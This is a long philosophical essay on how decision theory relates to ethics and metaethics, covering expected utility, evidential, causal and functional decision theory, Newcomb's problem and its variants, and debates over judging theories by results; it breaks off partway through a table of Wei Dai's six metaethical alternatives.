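# Whether the principles of decision theory belong to ethics

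## What decision theory, ethics and metaethics each claim

Decision theory studies how one should choose, given one's ends and one's uncertainty about the results of one's acts. Normative ethics studies which ends are worth pursuing and which acts are right or wrong. Both subjects are normative, meaning that they concern what someone should do, believe or want rather than what is the case. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Some treat the principles of decision theory as part of ethics in a broad sense. Others treat them as standards of rational choice with no particular connection to morality, or as attitudes that people happen to hold. A few have tried to derive morality from them.

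Ordinary choices often involve both ethics and decision theory. In the forum essay *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel imagines someone considering a new job in a new city. That person might wonder how to balance a partner's preferences against their own, whether they have any obligation to do useful work, and whether to play it safe or take a risk. The first two questions are about ends and what people owe one another. The third is different, because someone could have settled exactly how good or bad each possible outcome of the move would be and still not know whether the chance of a good result justifies the risk of a bad one.

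### Expected utility and its variants

The orthodox answer is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how desirable an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that staying put has a certain result with a utility of 50. Moving has a 60 per cent chance of working out, with a utility of 80, and a 40 per cent chance of going badly, with a utility of 20. The expected utility of moving is then

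0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 48 + 8 = 56,

which is more than 50, so the rule favours the move.

Much depends on where the utilities come from. If they measure strength of desire, a cautious person can accept every figure above and still stay, because a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth only 20 seems too great a risk. Risk-weighted expected utility, a rival rule, lets an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes like this. But many theorists derive utilities from preferences instead. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with holidays. Someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery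 with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must then have a utility of 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

On this scale, staying put gets a 50 only if the person would be indifferent between staying and a move with even odds. Someone who refuses to move at 60 per cent gives staying a higher number, and breaks no rule as long as their other preferences are consistent with this. This is why the same encyclopedia entry describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

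Decision theorists also disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* traces the split to a theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Jeffrey weighted outcomes by their probability given the act, which doesn't distinguish outcomes the act causes from outcomes that merely go along with it. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which grew out of Jeffrey's work, is the view that one should choose the act that, once taken, gives reason to expect the best results. Causal decision theory (CDT), which Allan Gibbard and William Harper put forward in 1978, is the view that one should choose the act that would cause the best expected results. Its defenders replace Jeffrey's probability with the probability that the outcome would follow if one were to do the act.

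The two views agree in most decisions, but they disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose that most people who accept jobs in distant cities are restless, and that restless people are unhappy wherever they live. A follower of EDT who is unsure whether they are restless may treat accepting the job as evidence that they are, and lean towards staying. A follower of CDT will ignore this evidence when deciding, since moving does not make anyone restless.

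Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) add a third view in *Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The difference from CDT matters when something else, such as a copy of the agent or a machine that predicts it, runs the same procedure. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box with money or left it empty, based on its forecast of one's choice.

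Each of these views can be read as a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act the one to take, or as a decision procedure, which is a method for arriving at an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* credits the distinction to R. Eugene Bales, who drew it in 1971. Someone might believe that moving house is the right choice because of its expected utility, and also that the best way to choose is to sleep on it and trust the feeling in the morning, because people are bad at guessing their own utilities. Evidence that a procedure works well is therefore not by itself evidence for the criterion that shares its name. Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT a normative principle and also recommend it on the ground that its followers end up with more money or utility in a range of problems. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*,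 objects that its defenders are mostly asking about procedures, while academic decision theorists are asking about criteria.

The same mathematics is also used to predict and explain what people do. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single way of filling in the details of decision theory allows it to guide, assess and explain choices all at once. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of Bermúdez's book, finds this mostly convincing but resists the conclusion that the theory can therefore do none of these jobs. Buchak suggests that a theory might be a sound standard for assessing a choice without being much use to the person making it.

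### Metaethics and realism

Metaethics is the study of what ethical claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. According to PhilPapers' *Meta-ethics*, a central question of metaethics is whether there are ethical facts independent of mental attitudes and social norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains this independence with a diamond, which is carbon whatever anyone thinks about it. The diamond may be worth $1,000, but it would be worth less if everybody came to think so.

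Normative realism is the view that some claims about what people should do are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, just as the claim that diamond is carbon is. Anti-realists deny this in two main ways. Error theorists hold that every claim that someone should do something is false. Non-cognitivists hold that such sentences cannot be true or false, because people use them to express attitudes rather than to describe anything.

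None of this is unique to morality. "You should maximise expected utility" is as much a claim about what to do as "you should keep your promises". Garfinkel points out that nearly all the standard objections to moral realism, about what moral facts could be and how anyone could detect them, apply equally to every other kind of normative fact.

### How the two disciplines have shared the work

Moral philosophers and decision theorists have mostly worked separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes the conventional division of labour. Moral philosophers assess acts whose results are known. Decision theorists take those assessments as given, add probabilities, and work out how to act rationally under uncertainty, which on this view requires no further moral input.

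The same entry offers a simple case against the arrangement. One person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below, and another throws one without checking whether anybody is below. The moral difference between them has to do with intention and with imposing a risk on someone who has not agreed to it, and is not obviously a difference in probability. A decision theorist could reply by including intentions and violated rights in the description of each outcome. According to the entry, this only partly answers the objection, because the moral significance of taking the risk is not a property of any of the possible outcomes.

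Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, a chapter in a history of moral philosophy, reports the same separation, with fairness, justice and individual rights largely absent from decision theory, whose practitioners usually begin with a person's own interests. Yet moral philosophers have borrowed heavily from it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, use expected utility when those results are uncertain. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Harsanyi had these people maximise expected utility, which led to utilitarianism. Rawls had them make the worst possible outcome as good as it could be, which led to principles that favour the worst off. Much of the difference between their theories of justice thus comes from a disagreement about how to choose under uncertainty.

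The formal tools that ethicists borrow from decision theory are also not entirely neutral between ethical views. *Risk* gives the example of someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, because they are especially concerned to prevent disasters. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who counts all deaths equally and maximises expected utility must accept the second risk instead. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* concludes that standard decision theory has room for some versions of non-consequentialist ethics, but that others fit it less easily.

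### Four classifications

One way to classify decision principles is to place them in a single normative domain, with one part about ends and another about means. Garfinkel, who draws mainly on the philosopher Derek Parfit, calls this domain practical rationality. It covers every question about what people should do, and both ethics and decision-making under uncertainty are branches of it. Depending on the writer, "ethics" may mean the whole domain or only one branch.

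Many philosophers instead regard decision theory as a separate theory of rationality, which binds people only relative to the ends they already have. This view is usually traced to David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. As Buchak explains the position, nobody can criticise an end as irrational, but one can criticise a person for choosing means that are insufficient for it. Buchak adds that expected utility theory goes further, because the advice to take the means to one's ends does not pick out any act when it is uncertain which act will achieve them. Ranking acts by the probability-weighted average of their utilities is therefore a substantive proposal that needs its own defence.

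Gibbard, who helped to found causal decision theory, is also a leading defender of the idea that normative judgements are attitudes. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) describes this account of words such as "warranted" as a form of expressivism, the family of views on which normative statements express states of mind. On the version he published in 1990, to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. Someone who calls causal decision theory correct is then endorsing a way of choosing, much as someone who praises honesty is endorsing a way of dealing with people. A person's norms and plans can still conflict with one another, so the view does not imply that every set of normative judgements is acceptable.

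David Gauthier treated ethics as a branch of the theory of rational choice. As Eggleston explains, Gauthier argues that a person usually does better in life by being firmly disposed to keep certain moral rules, such as the rule against breaking promises, even though breaking them would sometimes be to the person's advantage. He then adds the principle that if it is rational to be disposed to follow a rule, it is rational to do what the rule requires. Keeping a promise can therefore be rational even when breaking it would benefit the person more, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a moral premise. The added principle is unorthodox, because most decision theorists hold that an act is rational only if the act itself best serves the person's interests.

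These classifications are partly compatible. An expressivist could agree with Garfinkel that ethics and decision theory form one domain, and also hold that both consist of attitudes.

### Why the label could matter

David Enoch, a realist whom Garfinkel quotes, doubts that the distinction between moral and other reasons matters much. He thinks that once someone knows they have a reason to do something, and what the reason is, learning whether it counts as moral hardly helps them deliberate. That seems right for the person with the job offer.

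Philosophers disagree about whether expected utility determines if a person's conduct is right or only if it is rational. Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a partial cure a utility of 90, a full cure 100 and death −100. Drug A then has an expected utility of 90, and each of the others has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe drug A. For the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, an act is rational if it has the best expected utility, but right only if its actual consequences are best. Jill therefore acts rationally but wrongly, because drug A is certain not to produce the best outcome. Jackson makes rightness itself depend on expected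 value, so in his view Jill acts rightly.

The choice of decision theory can also change what a moral theory requires. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* contends that consequentialists can give due weight to the question "What if everybody did that?" by adjusting the decision theory they use to select acts, while still evaluating acts rather than rules. Whether decision principles are values or truths about rationality also affects who should settle disputes about them. If they are values, people reflecting on their values should consider these principles too, and may reasonably end up with different ones. A whole society could be wrong about them if they are truths about rationality.

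### Three questions for any principle

A principle can apply to people whatever their ends are in two different ways. Expected utility maximisation is meant to apply to saints and thieves alike because it leaves open what they should want. The prohibition on theft is also meant to apply to both, but because a thief's desires don't excuse theft. Only principles of the first kind have the neutrality that people usually claim for a theory of rationality. A principle that binds only people who happen to want something, such as money, has less authority than either kind.

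Another test is whether breaking the principle wrongs someone or is only a mistake. Someone who prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z will swap X for Y, swap Y for Z, and then pay a little to get X back, ending up where they began but poorer. That is a mistake, and nobody else has grounds for complaint. But if Jill prescribes drug B, she gambles with another person's life, and she deserves blame even if the patient recovers. A principle about risk may therefore belong to decision theory when people take risks for themselves and to ethics when they take risks for somebody else.

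Finally, Garfinkel describes a case in which facts about results could not settle a dispute over the principle. The devil offers a dying man, who cares only about pleasure and pain, a year of certain torture in exchange for a lollipop and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure. The torture and the chance of pleasure cancel out in expectation, so the lollipop makes the expected value of the deal positive. Someone who believes in maximising expected value will tell the man to accept, while someone who believes in risk aversion will tell him to refuse. They already agree about every possible outcome and its probability, so more information about these would not resolve their disagreement.

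The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* challenges the natural idea that the better decision theory is the one whose recommendations lead to better results. It lists eight ways to make that idea precise. One test compares how people who in fact choose as each theory recommends tend to fare, and EDT beats CDT on it. Another test is which choice would have the better result if a miracle overrode the agent's nature at the moment of choice, and CDT wins on that one. According to the post, once people agree on a test, they have nothing left to argue about. Anyone who thinks one test is right needs a reason for preferring it, and the reason cannot be that it picks out the theory with the best results, because the tests differ on what counts as the best results.

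## Newcomb's problem and the appeal to better results

If the best decision theory were the one whose followers get the best results, people could identify it by observation, much as they find out which of two drugs works better. Decision theory would then be a factual subject, but ethics would still be different, because nobody can observe which ends are worth pursuing. The usual example in favour of judging decision theories by their results is Newcomb's problem, in which people who follow CDT reliably end up with less money.

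### The two calculations

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a standard version of it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that the person would take only that box. The predictor is usually right, and the person knows all of this.

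| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the person makes, and that the person values every dollar equally. A follower of EDT weights the outcomes by their probability given the choice. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of 1,000,000p. Taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, because someone who takes both finds the opaque box full only if the predictor made a mistake. One box is therefore better when

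1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

2,000,000p > 1,001,000

p > 0.5005.

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box is worth $990,000 in expectation and taking both is worth $11,000.

A follower of CDT reasons that the choice can't change what is already in the box. Let q be the person's probability, before choosing, that the opaque box is full. The expected value of taking only the opaque box is $1,000,000q, and that of taking both is $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and the calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy.

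Both followers maximise expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, traces the difference to the rule that the columns of a table like the one above must be independent of the choice. If this means causally independent, the table follows the rule, and taking both boxes is better in each column. If it means probabilistically independent, the table breaks the rule, because the choice is evidence about which column one is in. The columns would have to be "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" instead. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and $0 if wrong, while taking both yields $1,000 if right and $1,001,000 if wrong, so neither choice is better in both columns.

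The two sides agree on one point. As Schwarz notes elsewhere, anyone who, before the predictor makes the forecast, can bind themselves to taking one box should do so, since this would cause the million to be there. But binding turns one's later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. The agreement does not extend to someone who has made no such commitment and still has to decide in front of the boxes.

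### Yudkowsky's case for judging by results

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that "Rational agents should WIN". By winning he means achieving one's goals, which can include other people's happiness. In his version of the problem, the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega, which has been right in all 100 games so far. Players who took one box each left with a million dollars, and those who took both left with a thousand. Yudkowsky proposes to look first at which agents leave with the most money and work out from that what is reasonable. He would even give up Bayesian reasoning, which he otherwise recommends, if it systematically earned less than some alternative because of the decisions it led to.

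Two-boxers often reply that Omega rewards irrational people, and that rational people can't help losing out. Yudkowsky answers that Omega gives the million to anyone it expects to take one box, however they arrive at that choice. He contrasts Omega with a being who pays only people who list their options in English and pick the last one in alphabetical order. Someone who picked the same option for another reason would get nothing from that being. With Omega, people can use any method of reasoning they like, and Yudkowsky thinks they should use one that gets them the million.

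Yudkowsky also quotes a dialogue by James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, in which Rachel has taken both boxes and Irene has taken one. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type of person who takes one box, but says this means she wants the options Irene had, not that she approves of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky thinks this admission undermines Rachel's position, because she envies Irene only for a decision she could have made herself.

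The table shows why Rachel can resist. Her opaque box was empty and Irene's was full. If the contents had stayed the same, Rachel would have left with nothing by taking only the opaque box, and Irene would have left with $1,001,000 by taking both. Whether Rachel envies Irene's choice or her full box depends on whether we let the contents change when we imagine Rachel choosing differently. Followers of EDT and CDT already disagree about whether to do that. Rachel accepts that one-boxers are richer on average, but denies that this comparison bears on what she should have done.

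Yudkowsky raises the stakes to make the denial harder. An asteroid is heading for Earth, the first box holds a deflector that works 10 per cent of the time, and the second may hold one that always works. He asks whether anyone would still care about being reasonable. The example usefully discourages readers from treating the problem as a game, but a two-boxer who cares enormously about the Earth will still think leaving a deflector behind can't help.

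### Choosing a measure of success

Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and later published the objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One objection uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If the large box contains a million dollars, a follower of CDT takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, while a follower of FDT takes only the large box and gets $1,000,000. If the large box is empty, the follower of CDT gets $1,000 and the follower of FDT gets nothing. Followers of CDT therefore always do better than followers of FDT who face the same boxes. But followers of FDT do far better overall, because they nearly always see a full box, while followers of CDT nearly always see an empty one.

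Schwarz accepts that the broader comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. Which design does best still depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might be punishing followers of FDT, and on what the agent cares about. People who are known never to pay blackmailers receive fewer threats, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this among the advantages of FDT. Schwarz points out that a follower of CDT with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission would also refuse to pay. To get an agent that does well in a world like ours, Schwarz would build one that follows CDT and cares about what happens to others.

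In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an online exchange from June 2026, a defender of FDT responds to the example about punishment. The defender argues that for any theory, someone can imagine a world that rewards people for not following it, and that the test should leave out such "unfair" worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem.

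Schwarz asks what kind of dependence this is. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. A follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. The only reading Schwarz can find on which FDT does best in many fair problems seems made to fit FDT.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, after collecting passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares appear to measure success in different ways. Some passages refer to the utility an agent collects over a lifetime, others to averages over repeated plays of one problem, and others to expected utility. Expected utility can't show which theory is better, because a follower of CDT believes that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility.

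Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill with a precise measure of a policy, its expected utility according to the prior (the probabilities before the agent observed anything). MacAskill objected that, by this measure, people who had expected to prefer avocado to hummus should eat an avocado sandwich even after tasting both and finding that they prefer hummus. The objection fails because, as Demski explained, "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" is also a policy, and it has the highest expected utility according to the prior.

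MacAskill's case Bomb is a harder test. Someone must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the person to take Right, and would have left the box empty if she had expected them to take Left. She makes one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. Nobody else exists in the universe, so the choice can't affect anyone's later behaviour.

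Let D be the sum of money whose loss the person would consider as bad as burning to death. If their policy is to take Left even when they see a bomb there, the predictor would plant one only by mistake. Before they see whether there is a bomb, the expected loss from this policy is D/10²⁴, while the expected loss from a policy of taking Right is about $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy for any D below $10²⁶, which is far more money than has ever existed. But someone who already sees the bomb will lose D by taking Left and $100 by taking Right.

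FDT favours Left, which MacAskill considers absurd. He holds that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the best outcome. Demski replies that anyone stating a decision problem should say how people get into it, and should assess an agent over that whole process. His measure answers the complaint about vagueness. But a person can use it to guide action only if they already accept that they should keep giving weight to possibilities they now know are closed, which MacAskill rejects.

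### The lottery ticket and the square root

Predictors aren't needed to make "winning" unclear. In a discussion below *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel imagines a ticket that costs a dollar and has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying a billion and one "win points". If a dollar is worth one point, buying the ticket has an expected value of

1,000,000,001 / 1,000,000,000 = 1.000000001 points,

which is slightly more than the price. The buyer maximises expected winnings and is almost certain to lose. Someone who looked only at who in fact ended up ahead would conclude that nearly everybody who refused the ticket chose better. Wei Dai, another contributor to work on decision theory, adds that the person who wins most may only have been lucky.

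It would be natural to say that rational people are those who maximise expected winnings, whether or not they win. Garfinkel's second example concerns the grounds for saying so. Imagine an agent who first takes the square root of how desirable each outcome is and then maximises the expected value of that. If the agent has a single point and must stake it on the ticket, keeping it scores √1 = 1. Buying the ticket scores

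√1,000,000,001 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00003,

so this agent refuses. The refusal breaks none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which allow an agent to maximise the expected value of the square root of desirability just as well as that of desirability itself.

Garfinkel objects to removing the difficulty by defining "rational" as "maximises expected winnings". On that definition, Garfinkel argues, the statement "it is rational to maximise expected winnings" would be empty, and someone who declined the ticket on principle would not be disagreeing with anybody. Yudkowsky does not offer such a definition. In the 2008 essay he uses "rationality" as a label for his beliefs about how to win, and mainly warns people not to hold on to a method that makes them lose what they care about. The warning is sensible, but people can't use it to decide whether to buy the ticket.

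### Four meanings of "winning"

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), who work on AI safety, report in *Winning isn't enough* that many of their colleagues feel one can choose between decision theories by picking whichever gets the most utility. They consider what this might mean and find that each interpretation either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or aims at something other than what the person ultimately cares about.

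One meaning of "better results" is avoiding dominated strategies, which are plans that a person is certain are worse for them than another available plan. Several theorems show that people who avoid them behave as if they had precise probabilities and maximised expected utility. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that this leaves open which probabilities those are, and doesn't require anyone to reason with probabilities at all. A person might think only that the chance of a war is somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent, rule out any plan that does worse than some alternative on every figure in that range, and choose among the remaining plans on moral grounds. They too can avoid sure losses if they take some care to stick to earlier plans.

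This test is nevertheless the most promising one for critics of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory does badly in a world that rewards people for following a different one, so they looked for a case in which a follower of CDT gives money away despite being free to decline at no loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase at most one. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not purchase. Her predictions are 75 per cent accurate. The purchased box therefore has a 25 per cent chance of containing the money, and buying it loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

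A follower of CDT calculates with the probabilities they had before choosing. The seller filled at least one of the boxes, so at least one must have a probability of a half or more of containing $3. Buying that box appears to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so they buy it. A defender of CDT can dispute that this is a mistake, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate an expected loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer foresees purchasing a box on Tuesday and, treating that purchase as a future event rather than a present choice, expects it to lose $0.25. They therefore pay the $0.20 to avoid it. This is a certain loss, and they could have avoided it by refusing both offers.

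This is a more serious problem for CDT than Newcomb's, because the buyer can't use Rachel's excuse that she never had Irene's options. A defender can still say that each decision was the best one at the time. On Monday the buyer can't control what they will do on Tuesday, and given what they will do, paying is right. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention a view on which a person at different times counts as different decision-makers, so nobody is irrational merely because Monday's and Tuesday's choices combine badly. Many people will find that hard to believe, but a sure loss doesn't refute it.

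"Winning" could also mean converging on good results in the long run. Some methods for choosing among options provably approach the best possible performance as the number of trials grows. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that people rarely observe the outcomes they care about most, such as whether a policy averts a catastrophe, and that some mistakes leave no chance to try again. Repeating Newcomb's problem would also change it. If the predictor learns from past rounds, even a follower of CDT has a causal reason to take one box now, because doing so makes the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box in later rounds.

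Winning might instead mean having a good track record. Going with one's gut works fairly well for judging other people's character and badly for picking stocks. Clifton and DiGiovanni infer that past success matters only where there is reason to think that whatever produced it is still at work. That belief needs support too, and if the support is another track record, the same question applies to it. At some point a person has to rely on a principle such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. They cannot defend the razor by its past success without assuming that the simplest pattern will continue.

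The remaining option is to judge a method by its fit with intuition, so that it performs well if it recommends what already seemed right. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would be abandoning their own standard by doing this, because a recommendation can feel right without leading to good consequences. They conclude that people must also rely on principles they accept without appeal to performance, such as Occam's razor or the principle of giving equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to tell apart.

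Some readers objected that nobody holds the view the essay attacks. One knew of no one who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to settle what to do. The two authors replied that arguments from sure loss are common in the literature, and another reader pointed to people who call one-boxing objectively better because it makes more money. The objection is fair for the first of the four meanings, since hardly anyone relies on dominance alone, but less fair for the essay as a whole. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that every rule is open to revision except the rule of winning, which excludes principles that people accept on other grounds.

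### Whether intuitions about cases can decide

If people can't choose between decision theories by their results, they might compare the theories' verdicts with their own convictions. Philosophers often write that CDT or EDT gets a case "right", as though the answer were known in advance. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *How to not do decision theory backwards* that this is a mistake, and gives the example of a friend who goes to a casino to play a new dice game. The rules are so complicated that the friend can't work out the odds. But the friend thinks they should obviously play, so they assign a high probability to winning and then point out that playing has a positive expected value.

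DiGiovanni argues that to judge that one should take a certain act is to judge that there are decisive reasons for it. The judgement is not itself one of those reasons, so a strong feeling that one should take one box adds nothing to the case for taking it. An intuition about reasons, such as "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B, prefer A", is different because it seems plausible in its own right and doesn't depend on a deeper, unstated consideration. On this account, thinking about cases helps one discover possible reasons, which one must then assess on their merits.

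In one version of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous benefits, a stranger who has proved to be entirely truthful asks for $5,000 that would otherwise go to a malaria charity. In return he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on seven, turn the accessible universe into a utopia. Almost everyone feels they should refuse. A theorist can reach that verdict by putting an upper limit on utility, so that no outcome is good enough to make up for such long odds. DiGiovanni objects that a utility function should represent how much a person values things, so the theorist ought to ask whether a utopia really is less than a trillion times as good as saving a life, and cannot get the answer from a wish to keep the $5,000. Yudkowsky made a related complaint in 2008 about philosophers who would limit utility to escape a sure loss.

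The same objection applies to FDT. Its defenders often recommend it because it gives attractive verdicts in many problems, including cooperation with an exact copy of oneself. DiGiovanni thinks we should first settle whether a person is, as FDT supposes, an algorithm that can run in several places at once, and then derive the verdicts from the answer. But critics of FDT are open to the objection too. Schwarz calls its advice on blackmail insane, while conceding that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. MacAskill's criticism based on Bomb is less open to the objection, because he states the principle he thinks FDT violates.

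Many philosophers would defend the appeal to cases as part of reflective equilibrium, the method of revising judgements about particular cases and general principles until they fit together. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this method. In the usual version, a judgement about a case directly supports the principles that agree with it. In one reconstruction of the debate about runaway trolleys, for example, Judith Thomson's conviction that a bystander may divert a trolley to kill one person instead of five has independent credibility. DiGiovanni rejects this version on the grounds that a verdict doesn't become a reason by fitting into a coherent system. In the other version, judgements about cases are only clues to reasons that one has not yet found. DiGiovanni has no objection to this version but expects little from it.

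A defender of reflective equilibrium could say that people often know that a reason exists before they know what it is. A mathematician who finds a counterexample to a theorem knows that the proof contains a mistake, even if finding the mistake takes another month. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that nobody can tell whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because the long-term effects are unforeseeable. But he suspects that one of his own premises is false, though he can't say which.

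DiGiovanni answers that people get plenty of practice at finding reasons that are easy to put into words, and the feedback may have taught them when to trust their hunches about such reasons. They get hardly any practice with reasons that still elude them after years of thought, so they have no grounds for confidence that a persistent intuition reflects such a reason. The comparison with mathematics supports this, because a mathematician can check a counterexample by calculation, but nobody has an equivalent way to check whether to take one box.

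The line between verdicts and reasons is harder to defend. DiGiovanni's own example of a reason, that one should prefer A if it would certainly cause better consequences than B, implies that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who finds this principle obvious might find it less so after considering Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni can say that the case drew their attention to something they had overlooked, that a choice can be strong evidence about what is in the box, and that they then reassessed the principle on its merits. A defender of reflective equilibrium will say that their method already works this way, and will ask why a feeling about a whole class of choices deserves more trust than a feeling about one member of the class. DiGiovanni has to answer that the principle, unlike the bare verdict, identifies something that makes an act worth choosing.

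That answer seems right, but few people in this debate rely on verdicts alone. One-boxers point to the correlation between the choice and the boxes' contents, and two-boxers to the fact that the contents are already fixed. Under DiGiovanni's method, they would argue about these considerations directly, as Wolfgang Spohn does. Spohn holds that a person deliberating in front of the boxes is finding out what they were already committed to doing, and that this earlier commitment caused the prediction, so even CDT favours taking one box. People can discuss whether this describes deliberation well without first agreeing on how many boxes to take, though they may still disagree about which consideration matters more.

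### What the payoffs leave open

Garfinkel observes that supporters of CDT and EDT agree about how much money each kind of agent will tend to earn in Newcomb's problem. They also agree about what each choice would cause and what it would be evidence for. They disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice.

Part of the disagreement may arise because, as MacAskill complains, one side is asking about procedures and the other about criteria of rightness. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, describes the debate as an impasse and takes up a similar suggestion about writers on LessWrong, an online forum where FDT has many supporters. Which agent to build for a world full of predictors is a factual question, provided that the designer specifies the world and the measure of success. Garfinkel expects that even a causal decision theorist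 would advise the designer against building an agent that always follows CDT. MacAskill goes further and proposes to assess acts and characters separately, both by their causal effects. It can then be right to become someone who cooperates and keeps promises, even though some of that person's acts are not the best available.

Suppose someone is already facing the two boxes and never had the chance to bind themselves. The designer's answer helps them only if they accept Gauthier's claim that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. Most decision theorists reject that claim, and knowing more about who leaves with how much money would not show whether they are right. Clifton and DiGiovanni compare this situation to ethics, where people who doubt that any principle is true independently of human attitudes can still reflect on which principles they find most compelling.

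## Metaethical positions that include a claim about decision theory

Many people who reject moral facts still believe in facts about rationality. They think no fact makes it true that everyone should care about strangers, but they also think that someone who does care is making a mistake if they ignore the odds when trying to help. Garfinkel notes in *Realism and Rationality* that philosophers rarely discuss metaethics and decision theory together. As a result, it is often unclear whether a self-described anti-realist also rejects facts about rationality.

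### Wei Dai's six alternatives

In the forum post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes six positions, ordered roughly from the one on which there are the most normative facts to the one on which there are none. Dai finds all six plausible and does not choose between them.

| Wei Dai's label | Values | Decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Realist and internalist | There are facts about which preferences everyone should have. Species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them, so most intelligent beings have similar preferences. | There are facts about which decision theory to use. Wei Dai compares the facts about preferences to them. |
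| 2. Realist and externalist | There are facts about what everyone should value, but they move only part of each mind. Most beings end up with some shared moral values and some of their own. | Wei Dai does not mention decision theory, but expects these beings to build or become rational agents, which assumes some standard of rationality. |
| 3. Relativist | There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into preferences. | There are probably facts about what is rational. Wei Dai thinks it would be strange if these existed without any facts about how to become rational. |
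| 4. Subjectivist | There are no facts of that kind either. But each person's reflection leads to a stable set of preferences, which they can call their real values. | Wei Dai does not say, but still writes of becoming or building a rational agent. |
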